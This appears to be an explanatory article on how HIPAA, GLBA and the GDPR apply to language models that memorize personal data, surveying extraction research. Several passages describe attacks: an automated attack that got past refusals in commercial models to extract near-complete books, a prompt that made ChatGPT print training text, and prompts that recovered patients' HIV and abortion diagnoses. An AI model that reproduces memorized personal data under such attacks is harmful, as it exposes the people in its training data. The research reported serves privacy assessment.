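# HIPAA, GLBA and the GDPR applied to AI models that memorize personal data

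## What data laws regulate and what a language model stores

Data protection laws govern what organisations may do with information about people. Legislators wrote most of them with files and databases in mind, where staff can find the information about a given person. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, store information differently. Developers train them on scraped websites, licensed archives and often their own users' chats, so personal details inevitably get in unless someone removes them, as King and Saade (2026) point out in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*. The finished model can sometimes reproduce these details word for word, even though its files contain only numbers.

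The US health privacy law HIPAA, the US financial privacy law GLBA, and the European Union's GDPR impose similar duties on whoever holds personal information. Some of those duties are much easier to apply to a language model than others.

### Records and the duties that come with them

In a database, a record is usually one row of a table. A hospital's billing table might have a row for each patient, with columns for name, date of birth, diagnosis and balance, plus a unique identifying number. A clerk can use that number to find the row, then print it, correct a misspelled name or delete the row without changing any other patient's. Real systems also have backups and stray copies in other departments, but staff can still search for those copies.

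An organization that holds personal information covered by HIPAA, GLBA or the GDPR has up to six duties: to limit what it does with the information, keep it secure, show it to the person concerned, correct it, eventually delete it, and report any breach. Each law imposes a different set of these duties.

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) applies to health insurers, billing clearinghouses, and doctors and hospitals that bill electronically. It covers protected health information (PHI), which is identifiable health information held by these organisations or their contractors. These organisations may use PHI for treatment, payment and their own operations, but need the patient's authorisation for most other purposes. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the law, also requires them to include safeguards in their contracts with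 companies that handle PHI for them. *Access of individuals to protected health information* (2020), in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives patients the right to see their information in a "designated record set" for as long as it stays there. That set includes medical and billing records, insurers' claims systems, and any other group of records the organisation uses to make decisions about individuals.

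Under HIPAA, a record can be more than a database row. *§ 164.501 Definitions*, in the eCFR, the US government's online text of federal regulations, defines it as "any item, collection, or grouping of information that includes protected health information". The right of access applies whatever the format, according to HHS commentary reprinted in *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* by the law firm Bricker Graydon. The organisation has 30 days to respond to an access request and can extend that once by another 30, according to D3Rx's compliance guide *HIPAA Right of Access (45 CFR 164.524)*. Patients can also ask for corrections to the same set of records, but they have no general right to make a hospital delete anything.

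The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 (GLBA) binds financial institutions, including mortgage brokers, debt collectors, tax preparers and shops that issue their own credit cards, as well as banks. It covers nonpublic personal information (NPI), such as account balances, payment histories, loan application answers and even the fact that someone is a customer. Under the eCFR's *Privacy of Consumer Financial Information (Regulation P)*, an institution must tell customers about its privacy practices and let them opt out before it shares NPI with most outside companies. Regulation P's definition of "collect" was written with databases in mind. It means obtaining information that the institution organises or can retrieve by a person's name or identifying number.

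The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) Safeguards Rule covers security at the institutions the FTC regulates, which do not include banks. The rule, published in the eCFR as *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information*, requires a written security programme, encryption, access controls and regular testing. Institutions must also dispose of customer information within two years of last using it to serve the customer, with several exceptions, including one for information kept in a way that makes targeted disposal infeasible. GLBA gives customers no general right to see or correct the information an institution holds.

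The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, applies to almost any organisation established in the EU, and to organisations elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. It covers personal data, defined as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The regulation uses the concept of an orderly file, or "filing system", only to decide which paper records it covers. It covers automated processing whether or not the data are held in any structure, whereas HIPAA's access right depends on a defined set of records.

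The GDPR imposes all six duties. An organisation needs one of six legal grounds to process personal data and must keep to the purposes it specified when it collected the data. It must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data. Individuals can also demand erasure on several grounds, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data or when they have withdrawn the consent it relied on. *Right of deletion*, a notice from Spain's tax office, the Agencia Tributaria, reproduces the provision.

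| Duty | HIPAA | GLBA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit use | Treatment, payment and operations; most other uses need the patient's authorisation | Notice, and an opt-out before sharing with most outside companies | Specified purposes only, on one of six legal grounds |
| Secure | Safeguards, extended to contractors by contract | Written programme, encryption, access controls, testing | Appropriate technical and organisational measures |
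| Give access | Yes, to the designated record set | No general right | Yes |
| Correct | Yes, in the designated record set | No general right | Yes |
| Delete | No general right | Disposal within two years of last use, with exceptions | Yes, on listed grounds |
| Report a breach | To the people affected, within 60 days of discovery | To the FTC, within 30 days, if it involves 500 or more consumers | To the regulator, within 72 hours where feasible, if there is a risk; to the people affected if the risk is high |

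The breach-reporting deadlines in the last row come from three sources. D3Rx's *Designated Record Set* gives the HIPAA deadline, which runs from when the organisation discovers the breach, not from when it finishes investigating. The FTC's deadline is in the Safeguards Rule, and *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*, a guide by the German lawyer Thomas Helbing, explains the European deadline.

HIPAA and GLBA are sector laws that bind particular kinds of organisation, so they may cover a fact when one organisation holds it but not when another does. If a woman tells her doctor that she has epilepsy, the doctor's note is PHI. If she later mentions it under her own name on a public forum, the post is not PHI, and an AI company that scrapes it has no HIPAA duties towards her. The GDPR is a general law, so it also applies to the scraped post if the company is within its territorial reach, and it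 puts health data in a specially protected category. A hospital that trains a model on its own notes is therefore subject to HIPAA from the start, while a developer that trains on the open web is mostly subject to general laws such as the GDPR.

### Tokens, weights and training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In an example from Lemley and Cooper (2026), *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, "cat" may get a higher probability than "chair" or "moon" after "The dog barked at the". The model calculates these probabilities in many steps, using numbers called weights. Models often have billions of weights, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has about 70 billion.

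Training sets the weights. The developer runs a passage through the model, compares the predicted probabilities with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. This is repeated over an enormous amount of text. Each passage remains in the model only as tiny adjustments to the weights, mixed with the adjustments from all the other text. After training, the weights stay fixed unless someone later trains them further on a smaller dataset, which is called fine-tuning.

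After a user supplies a prompt, the software around the model picks a next token according to the computed probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer each time, small hardware differences aside. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "Harry" may lead to "Potter" on one run and "Truman" on the next, even though the weights are the same. Commercial products usually add a filter that blocks certain responses without changing the weights, so a chatbot can withhold text that its model still encodes.

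Lemley and Cooper, a law professor and a computer scientist, think it is fair to say that a model "stores" its training data, as long as the word isn't taken to mean that the model is a lookup table. Weights that predict a body of text well are, in a precise mathematical sense, a compressed form of it. The writer Ted Chiang once compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web, and Lemley and Cooper accept the comparison but add that parts of the picture are perfectly sharp. Even the people who build models generally cannot tell which parts are sharp or where in the weights they are. One can identify the bits that make up an ordinary file, but doing the same for data in a model is an open research problem, so a company that says it cannot locate a person's data in its weights may be telling the truth.

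### Four explanations for one answer

Suppose a clinic trains a model on its patients' notes. Someone then asks the model what condition a named patient has, and it answers "type 2 diabetes". Such an answer could be any of several different things, though people tend to call them all leaks.

A language model may store a patient's note in its weights. This is memorization, which Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, describes as a fact about the model. It is true whether or not anyone ever prompts the model. Extraction is a fact about outputs, and it happens when the model reproduces the memorized text in response to a prompt. Extraction requires memorization, but a model can memorize text that no one extracts. If researchers try a hundred prompts and get nothing, they have shown only that those prompts failed, and a better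 one might work.

The answer may also come from inference. If the question mentions that the patient takes metformin, a common diabetes drug, anyone could reasonably guess "type 2 diabetes", and the model can do so even if its weights store nothing from her note. King and Saade describe more troubling cases, in which a model helps someone identify the owner of a pseudonymous account, or infer a person's politics or sexual orientation, from scattered facts. Such inferences can harm a person as much as a leaked note, and removing the note from the training set would not prevent them.

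Finally, the answer may be a hallucination, plausible but made up. Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening sentences of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was in its training data, and the model continued in fluent prose that does not match the book. It did, however, name the hero, James Stark, whom the prompt had not mentioned. A single paragraph can therefore contain both memorized and invented details. For a patient, that could mean a correct birth date next to an illness she has never had, and a reader would have no way to tell which detail was true.

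Extraction, inference and hallucination can thus all produce the same words. Checking the clinic's files shows whether the answer is true, which exposes a hallucination. Telling extraction from inference is harder. It requires asking the same kind of question about patients whose notes were not in the training set and seeing whether the model does just as well. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison the condition for any claim of extraction. Its extreme case is a prompt that supplies a sentence and tells the model to repeat it. A capable model will do so perfectly whether or not the sentence was in its training data, so its success is not evidence of memorization.

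### Where is the phone number?

Probabilities make the difference between memorizing and guessing measurable. The probability that a model generates a particular sequence is the product of its next-token probabilities:

P(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | prompt, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the sequence, and each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and all the tokens before it.

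Suppose the clinic's notes include a patient's ten-digit phone number, and the model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9 at each step when prompted with her name and the words "phone number". The probability of the whole number is then 0.9^10, or about 35%. A model with no information about the number would give each digit a probability of one in ten, and the whole number one in ten billion. This calculation treats each digit as one token. Many models group digits, which changes little except the number of factors.

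Someone who can query a model once can usually query it again. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) uses this formula. Five attempts at 35% each give about an 88% chance of seeing the number, and ten give nearly 99%. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely digit, so it needs only one attempt when the correct digit has a probability of 0.9 at each step. It would still need only one at 0.6 per digit, although a random sample would then produce the number about once in 165 attempts.

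But almost any model has some tiny chance of printing almost any phone number. A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann therefore argue, in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), that memorization requires a probability high enough to rule out coincidence. The chance of a coincidental match here is higher than one in ten billion, the odds of blindly guessing all ten digits, because a prompt that names the patient's city nearly gives away the area code. A blind guess at the other seven digits succeeds once in ten million. The fair baseline is how often the model produces the right number for comparable patients outside its training set.

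Cooper gives the field's usual minimum for claiming extraction as 50 tokens, about 37 words, because shorter stretches of ordinary prose are often predictable. A phone number is far shorter, but nobody can predict ten arbitrary digits from the patterns of English, so a short identifier can probably be good evidence of extraction where a short phrase is not, given a proper comparison. This matters for privacy because the sensitive item is often a number or a name with a diagnosis attached. According to King and Saade, uncommon strings may also be more prone to memorization than common ones.

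The model in this example outputs the patient's number about one time in three, but no single weight holds it. A great many weights together make the model more likely to produce certain digits after a certain name, and those same weights help compute the answer to every other prompt. The clerk could overwrite the patient's row in the billing table, but the engineer has no such row to change, and altering the weights to suppress the number risks altering other answers too.

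A language model has no separate record for each person, which affects the six duties unequally. Access, correction and deletion all seem to require the holder to find what it has on one person. An organisation can limit use before training begins, while the data are still ordinary records, and it can guard a file of weights without knowing what is in it. But security also depends partly on locating data, because the Safeguards Rule requires institutions to let staff see only the customer information their jobs require, and a model has no rows on which to set such permissions. Breach reporting is difficult too, since a company has to know whose information got out.

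## How much training data can be recovered from models

Before a company can work out whose information leaked from a model, it needs some idea of how much can leak. Estimates published since 2021 range from a tenth of a percent to nearly a whole novel. Researchers tested different models and counted different things, and the difference in what they counted often matters more.

### The early experiments, 2021 to 2023

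Much of the later work builds on an experiment with GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described it in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). They generated 600,000 texts with the model and ranked them by signs of memorization, such as how confidently the model had predicted each token. Then they checked about 1,800 of the most suspicious texts by hand and found 604 pieces of memorized training data. These included software licences, code and other text that exists in many copies on the web, as Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) note in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*

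The team checked 1,800 of the 600,000 texts GPT-2 generated and found that 604, about a third, were memorized. The team picked those texts because they looked memorized, so one third is not a reliable estimate for all of the output. People often quote the result as 0.1%, which is 604 divided by 600,000, but the memorized share of the output is unknown because nobody checked the other 598,200 texts. Neither figure measures what fraction of the training data the model had stored, because the team started from the model's output and not from a list of training documents.

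Milad Nasr and colleagues tested larger models in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). For models with public training data, they used random five-token snippets from Wikipedia as prompts and counted the outputs that shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with that data. ChatGPT was harder to test because a model trained to hold conversations tends to answer a passage instead of continuing it. The team found an unusual prompt that made ChatGPT drop its conversational behaviour and print training text, including one verbatim string of slightly more than 4,000 characters. Its conversational training had hidden the memorized text without removing it. OpenAI had not published its training data, so the team compared the output with a large collection of text that OpenAI had probably used, again requiring 50 matching tokens.

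### Whole books from commercial models

By 2025 the big developers had added more safeguards against the extraction of training data. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how well these safeguards worked on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model only the first sentence or two of a book, told it to continue, and kept asking for more until it refused, reached the end of the book or used up the budget.

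Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the team used an automated attack to get past the refusals. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, this took 258 attempts with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1. The team counted only passages of at least 100 matching words that followed the book almost word for word and in the right order.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-verbatim passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
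|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The team tried thirteen books, eleven of them still in copyright in the United States. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of each of four books: the Harry Potter novel and *1984*, which are in copyright, and *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, which are not. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% or less, and the procedure failed on all four models for one romance novel, *The Duchess War*. As a check, the team also tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models. None of the models could continue its opening.

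These results cannot be used to rank the models, because the team used different settings for each. They also do not show what share of all books a model has memorized, because the team mostly chose titles that another model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have memorized heavily. All four models have newer successors, which may behave differently.

GPT-4.1's low score is also ambiguous because the model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. This shows that the refusal worked, but not whether the weights contain the second chapter. Gemini sometimes stopped because of a Google safeguard against reciting copyrighted text, until the team changed its settings. Testing a model only through its safeguards measures the combined effect of the model and the safeguards.

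In a test on *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote fluent scenes with the right characters and events but no long passage matching the book, so its score was zero. Counting only long matching passages is sensible for copyright, which protects an author's wording and not the underlying facts. But it misses many privacy leaks, because a model can reveal someone's illness without repeating any sentence from the training page that mentioned it.

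### What ordinary prompts bring out

Barmina and colleagues measured how much training data models reproduce both under deliberate attack and when nobody is trying to extract it. They used three models whose entire training data is public, so they could search that data for every output. They prompted each model with everyday sentences that did not appear in its training data and, separately, with the first 50 tokens of real training documents, which is the usual attack.

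When the prompts were ordinary sentences, at most 3 outputs in 10,000 were passages of 50 tokens or more that appeared whole in a training document. The attack raised this to between 14 and 52 in 10,000, depending on the model and the collection of text. When the researchers gave no prompt, or just one common word, the models reproduced about as much training text as under attack, or more, in three of the four pairings of model and collection tested. Most of it was licences, code and templates, much like what Carlini's team had found in GPT-2. None of the three models was a finished chatbot, so the rates for commercial products could well be different.

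The amount of training data counted as extractable also depends on how closely an output must match the original. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave an older Llama model a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and calculated a 14% probability that it would continue with the exact text. Greedy decoding never produced that text because it led to a slightly different version with a probability of 15%. A test for exact matches under greedy decoding would therefore have found no extraction. The exact text and two close variants together have a probability of at least 36%. For the open model OLMo 2 32B, the same study found that allowing small differences raised the share of extractable Wikipedia passages from 1.42% to 2.57%.

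### Ruling out a lucky guess

Strict matching can miss memorized text, but loose matching can count text that the model merely guessed. Researchers can address this by comparing the results with those for similar text the model never saw. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, by Cooper and colleagues, turns this informal check into a statistical test. For example, to find out whether a model has memorized a woman's phone number from a local sports club's website, a researcher could compare how readily the model produces her number with how readily it produces similar numbers that were not in its training data.

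1. The number is the candidate. The researcher computes the probability that the model produces it after the words that precede it on the page. That probability is the candidate's score.
2. The researcher collects controls, which are phone numbers from similar pages that first appeared after the model's training data ended. Suppose there are 999. The model cannot have memorized them.
3. The researcher scores each control in exactly the same way, with the same kind of prompt and the same settings.
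4. The researcher counts the controls that score at least as high as the candidate. Suppose there are four.

The result is called a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high) / (number of controls + 1) = (1 + 4) / (999 + 1) = 5/1000

The extra 1 counts the candidate, which joins the controls in a pool of 1,000. If the model had never seen the woman's number, that number would be equally likely to land at any place in the ranking, so it would have only a 5 in 1,000 chance of finishing in the top five.

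Before looking at any scores, the researcher has to decide how often a false alarm is acceptable. At a limit of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest control score. The woman's number scores above it, so the researcher may conclude that the model memorized her number. At a limit of 0.1%, her number would have to score above all 999 controls, and it does not. A stricter limit would require more controls, because 999 controls cannot produce a p-value below 1 in 1,000.

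The p-value of 0.005 means that about 0.5% of numbers the model has not seen would score at least this high. It is not the probability that the number was never memorized. The comparison also depends on the controls being similar to the candidate, which is hard to guarantee. The 1% limit on false alarms applies to each candidate separately, so a researcher who tested 10,000 unseen numbers should expect about 100 false alarms. A candidate below the threshold may still be memorized, since a different prompt might have given it a higher score.

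Cooper and colleagues ran such a comparison on OLMo 2 32B, with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after the data ended. They gave the model 50 tokens from each passage and checked whether it produced the next 10 exactly. It did so for 7.54% of the training passages. The corresponding false-positive rate, calculated from the unseen passages, was 1.84%, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction reflected good guessing. The comparison cannot show which matches were guesses.

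When asked for 50 tokens, the model succeeded on only 0.74% of training passages, but the false-positive rate fell to 0.04%. The only false positive was a supposedly unseen passage that turned out to be in the training data.

### Why researchers ask for 50 tokens

Researchers outside the big companies usually cannot see the training data, so they have trouble finding proper controls. The 50-token minimum match length is a rule of thumb for these cases. The chance of a coincidental match falls quickly with length because each additional word multiplies the ways a sentence could have continued.

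Cooper applies the rule to a recent paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. In its experiments, three leading models were fine-tuned on novels, given detailed plot summaries of passages from other books, and used to generate 100 attempts at each passage. The paper counted every run of five or more words that matched the book anywhere, and reported that a model could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper objects that five-word runs are often just ordinary English, and that the summaries supplied many of the names and phrases the models repeated. In one of the paper's comparisons, a model fine-tuned only on synthetic stories still "covered" 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale*, which the paper described as near-zero extraction.

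Cooper has a stake in the dispute because he or she helped develop rival methods, but the 19.4% figure is hard to explain away. Cooper accepts that the paper's longest passages, some of them hundreds of words, are real extractions. The dispute has practical consequences because people preparing copyright lawsuits had asked Cooper whether they could rely on the headline number.

Contact details never reach 50 tokens, so for them the matched comparison has to do the work that length does for novels.

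### Memorized, but out of reach

A matched comparison can also show that a model has memorized text that nobody will ever see it produce. Cooper and colleagues took books that were in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B and paired each with a later book by the same author, which the model could not have seen. They split the books into overlapping 50-token passages and scored them all. The highest score in the later book became the threshold for the earlier one, after they had removed quotations from older works. (The later *Hunger Games* novel, for example, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", which the model knew.)

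The probability thresholds for memorization were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. Unseen prose never scored higher, so a training passage with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, for example, counts as memorized even though the model is extremely unlikely to produce it. By this test, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Effectively none of another novel, *Killer Instinct*, was memorized. Someone making 100,000 attempts per passage could expect to extract only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. For a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second.

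This evidence is weaker than the Wikipedia result in one respect, because each threshold comes from a single later book and so has no guaranteed false-positive rate. The gap between 68.5% and 12.3% is still large enough to matter legally, because the answer for most of the novel depends on whether one asks what the weights contain or what a user could realistically extract from them.

### Personal details, where the findings conflict

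Most people's contact details, unlike books, are short, little known and not widely copied, and researchers disagree about how often models memorize them.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that most of the leakage reported so far was guessing. They tested three models in 32 languages, using real email addresses and phone numbers from a public training collection. They gave each model the 100 tokens immediately before an address or number and checked whether its most probable continuation contained it. The largest model reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers.

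The researchers then measured how much of each answer already appeared in the prompt, dividing the length of the longest run of characters the two shared by the length of the answer. This overlap averaged 0.90 for the email addresses the model got right and 0.50 for the ones it got wrong. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Many of the correct phone numbers came from pages that also listed a fax number or extension differing by only a digit or two. Among cases where the overlap was below 0.5, the success rate was nearly zero in every language.

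Prompts built from a person's name or other details did even worse, producing the right email address about 0.06% of the time. Around 80% of the successes were Gmail addresses, mostly ones that closely followed the person's name and that a stranger could also guess. Luo and colleagues also found that the models could complete addresses and numbers that were not in their training data when the prompt contained strong hints.

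Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) recovered far more in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*. They used English web pages from the Pile, a public training collection, and prompted models with the 200 tokens before each piece of personal data. GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model trained on the Pile, correctly produced 495 of 3,000 phone numbers, 726 of 4,695 email addresses and 1,020 of 9,005 Twitter handles, or between 11% and 17% of each kind.

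Several things could explain the gap. Nazare's team gave models trained mainly on English twice as much context, all of it in English. Luo's team tested multilingual models in 32 languages. Most importantly, Nazare's team did not check whether the prompts revealed the answers, so some of its successes may be guesses that Luo's team would exclude. Twitter handles are the most likely case, since they often resemble a name or username that appears nearby.

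Nazare's team also translated the prompts into four other languages. Hints such as a fax number or a name on the page should survive translation. With French prompts, GPT-J still answered with a phone number or similar detail 1,547 times in the phone-number test, but only 18 of the answers were right, down from 495 in English. Unless GPT-J performs badly in French, most of its correct English answers probably depended on the exact wording of the original page, which points to memorization. The test is less conclusive for the multilingual models, because one of them kept up to 91% of its Twitter handles after translation, which could reflect either memorization or hints in the prompt.

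Luo's method also has a weakness. Excluding every case with a strong hint removes the guesses, but it also removes any number that the model had memorized and could have guessed. The low-overlap cases show that memorization of isolated contact details was rare in these models, but not that every high-overlap answer was a guess. Comparing scores on the same kinds of pages from before and after the end of the training data would separate memorization from guessing better than excluding those cases. The study also covered only a model's initial training, not later fine-tuning.

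Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, tested models on facts about people instead of contact details. He took 200 people, half of them well known, from Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia's fact boxes. For each person, he used eleven phrasings to check whether a model ranked the true occupation, language, birthplace, gender or citizenship above 100 false alternatives. To allow for guesses based on a name's apparent origin, he subtracted the scores the model gave to similar-looking made-up names.

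Llama 3.1 8B ranked the true fact first 38.8% of the time for well-known people and 22.4% for lesser-known people. When one successful phrasing was enough, the rate for well-known people rose above 80%. This task is easier than reciting a phone number, because the model only has to rank the right answer above a list of wrong ones. Even the lesser-known people in the sample had a Wikidata entry, so the results may not apply well to people with no public profile.

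### Repetition and size

The clearest evidence that models can memorize personal facts comes from experiments with invented people. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) wrote biographies with made-up combinations of birthplaces, universities, birthdays, email addresses and long random identifiers. They inserted each biography into a model's training data 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with the number chosen at random. The biographies with no copies served as controls, which let the team distinguish memorization from guessing.

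After training on 16 copies of a biography, an 8-billion-weight model could pick out a missing detail with nearly 100% accuracy when the prompt supplied the rest of the biography. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the person's name. The model also memorized some details from a biography and not others, so it might memorize a person's email address but not their occupation.

The larger the training collection, the more often a text must be repeated for a model to memorize it. When Wei and colleagues trained the same model on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, it needed more copies of the same inserted biographies to memorize them. In smaller models, biographies that appeared only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end, while those in the last quarter were memorized best. A developer can therefore lower the risk by removing duplicates, adding other data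 or putting sensitive material first. Developers who train on patient notes or bank records usually have far less other text to mix in, so figures from web-scale models may not apply to their models.

Removing exact duplicates from training data gives only limited protection. In another test, facts were still recoverable after training on biographies that had been reworded each time, so that no two copies were identical. At high repetition, the larger model recalled facts from a name alone better after training on reworded copies than on exact ones. Software that deletes identical pages would not remove a person's address that appears on ten differently worded pages.

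Larger models generally memorize more. Nazare and colleagues tested three models trained on the Pile, and the larger ones produced more correct phone numbers: 138 for the model with 1.3 billion weights, 256 for the one with 2.7 billion and 495 for the one with 6 billion. But Staufer found that a Mistral model with 24 billion weights recalled fewer facts about lesser-known people than one with 7 billion (6.9% against 13.5%), and suggests that its developer may have filtered or deduplicated the training data.

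### What a regulator can do with a rate

A leak rate is useful for comparing models, or versions of the same model from before and after its developer removed duplicates from the training data. It can also show which kinds of information are easiest to extract. Before using a leak rate, a regulator would need to know what denominator the researchers used, what they supplied in the prompt and whether they had controls.

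A researcher who prompts a model with 200 tokens from a web page has to have the page, and someone who has the page can usually just read the phone number on it. The attack is therefore a good way to find out what is in the weights but a poor guide to what strangers will learn. It would be most worrying when the original page has been taken down and only part of it survives elsewhere. When Nazare and colleagues reworded the English prompts, they recovered only about a quarter to a third as many email addresses and Twitter handles.

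Even at a low rate, a widely used service could reproduce training text often. Barmina and colleagues found that, with ordinary sentences, up to 3 out of 10,000 answers reproduced a long passage of training text. At that rate, a service that answered 100 million requests a day would reproduce such passages 30,000 times a day. Some of those passages would be harmless, but the rate alone doesn't show how many.

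An average extraction rate does not show whose data is exposed. GPT-J correctly completed 495 of 3,000 phone numbers, or 16.5%, in a test that looked only at the model's most probable continuation. Anyone who enters the same prompts and uses greedy decoding will get those 495 numbers every time but none of the other 2,505, so 16.5% is not the chance that each person's number will come out.

The rights to see, correct and erase personal data belong to individuals, which weakens the argument, based on such averages, that memorization is too rare to regulate. Even if the average rate is one in a million, a model may reveal one person's number whenever someone asks for it. She can't tell from the rate whether this happens to her, so someone would have to test the model for her number.

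## HIPAA: a model trained on patient notes

*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of person-by-person test on a model trained on medical records. The team, from Stanford, MIT and other institutions, further trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights, on 378,035 clinical notes about 26,948 patients. The notes came from 192 small family practices in 44 US states and still contained names and dates of birth. Every patient had at least one of six sensitive diagnoses: anxiety, depression, bipolar disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), HIV or an abortion.

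### What an attacker needs to know

The researchers built each prompt from what an attacker might know about a patient, with some attackers knowing more than others. They removed anything that would give the diagnosis away, such as an HIV drug on the medication list. The model then wrote a clinical note from each prompt, and the researchers checked whether the note revealed the diagnosis.

| What the attacker knows | Who might know it | Average AUROC, six diagnoses | Abortion | HIV |
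|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, occupation, number of children | Acquaintances, anyone reading social media | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| The same, plus name | The same people | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| The same, plus some medications | Pharmacist, carer, relative | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit date, provider, practice | Billing staff, household members, anyone who sees an appointment reminder | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
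| Appointment details plus the reason for the visit | Someone with a leaked piece of the note | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| The same, plus the history of the current illness | Someone with a longer piece | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the model's notes separate patients who have a diagnosis from patients who do not. If you pick one patient of each kind at random, AUROC is the probability that the one with the diagnosis gets the higher score, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. When the score is only yes or no, AUROC is the average of the notes' accuracy among patients with the diagnosis and their accuracy among patients without it.

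Public demographics alone therefore recovered diagnoses at about chance level, while the details on an appointment reminder did much better. But the team calculated AUROC only from notes that said something about the diagnosis, and many said nothing. With the appointment details, 62 of the 200 notes for training patients in the HIV test mentioned HIV. Of those 62 patients, 49 had HIV. The reported rates imply that the notes correctly attributed HIV to 31 of the 49 and never attributed it to the other 13:

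AUROC = ½ × (31/49 + 13/13) = 0.82

The attack exposed about a third of the 91 patients with HIV among the 200. By the same calculation, it exposed 58 of the 101 patients who had had an abortion and wrongly identified one other patient as having had one. An attacker would learn nothing about most of the HIV patients, but could trust the diagnosis whenever the model's output included it.

The model might also have been guessing from age and sex. To check this, the team compared four groups of 100 patients for each diagnosis, covering patients inside and outside the training data, with and without the diagnosis. It matched the groups on age, sex and number of notes. With public information, the average AUROC was the same for patients inside and outside the training data. With the appointment details, it was 0.22 higher for those inside, and the gap was 0.32 for HIV and 0.29 for abortion. For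 patients outside the training data, then, the model did no better than chance on HIV and slightly better than chance on abortion. The matching was imperfect, since the proportion of men and women differed noticeably between HIV patients inside and outside the training data.

OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether each note revealed the diagnosis. A person rechecked 300 of its judgments and found that 19 of the 51 positive ones were wrong, mostly because GPT-5 had treated a symptom as proof of the diagnosis. The team then reviewed all 1,084 positive judgments based only on symptoms and reversed 890 of them. The figures above include these corrections.

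### Copied notes and copied templates

Ronaghi and colleagues also counted the words the model copied from patients' real notes. They treated any run of 30 tokens that matched the patient's training notes as memorized. When the prompt included the appointment details, 95.9% of the generated notes contained at least one such run. These notes drew on an average of 2.81 of the patient's notes, although the prompt described only the latest visit.

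Much of this text was not sensitive. Clinical notes are full of standard phrases, such as "negative for chest pain, shortness of breath", and 36% of the memorized tokens were this kind of template text. About 45% of the memorized passages appeared in more than one patient's notes, and about 5% appeared in the notes of more than 8,000 patients. The 95.9% figure therefore shows that the model had memorized its training notes, but it is weaker evidence of how often the model revealed sensitive information.

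Clinicians often paste parts of old notes into new ones, which makes the remaining text riskier because the same private sentence can appear many times in a patient's file. Of the memorized passages that were both revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in several of that patient's notes. Wei and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies showed that repetition strongly increases memorization.

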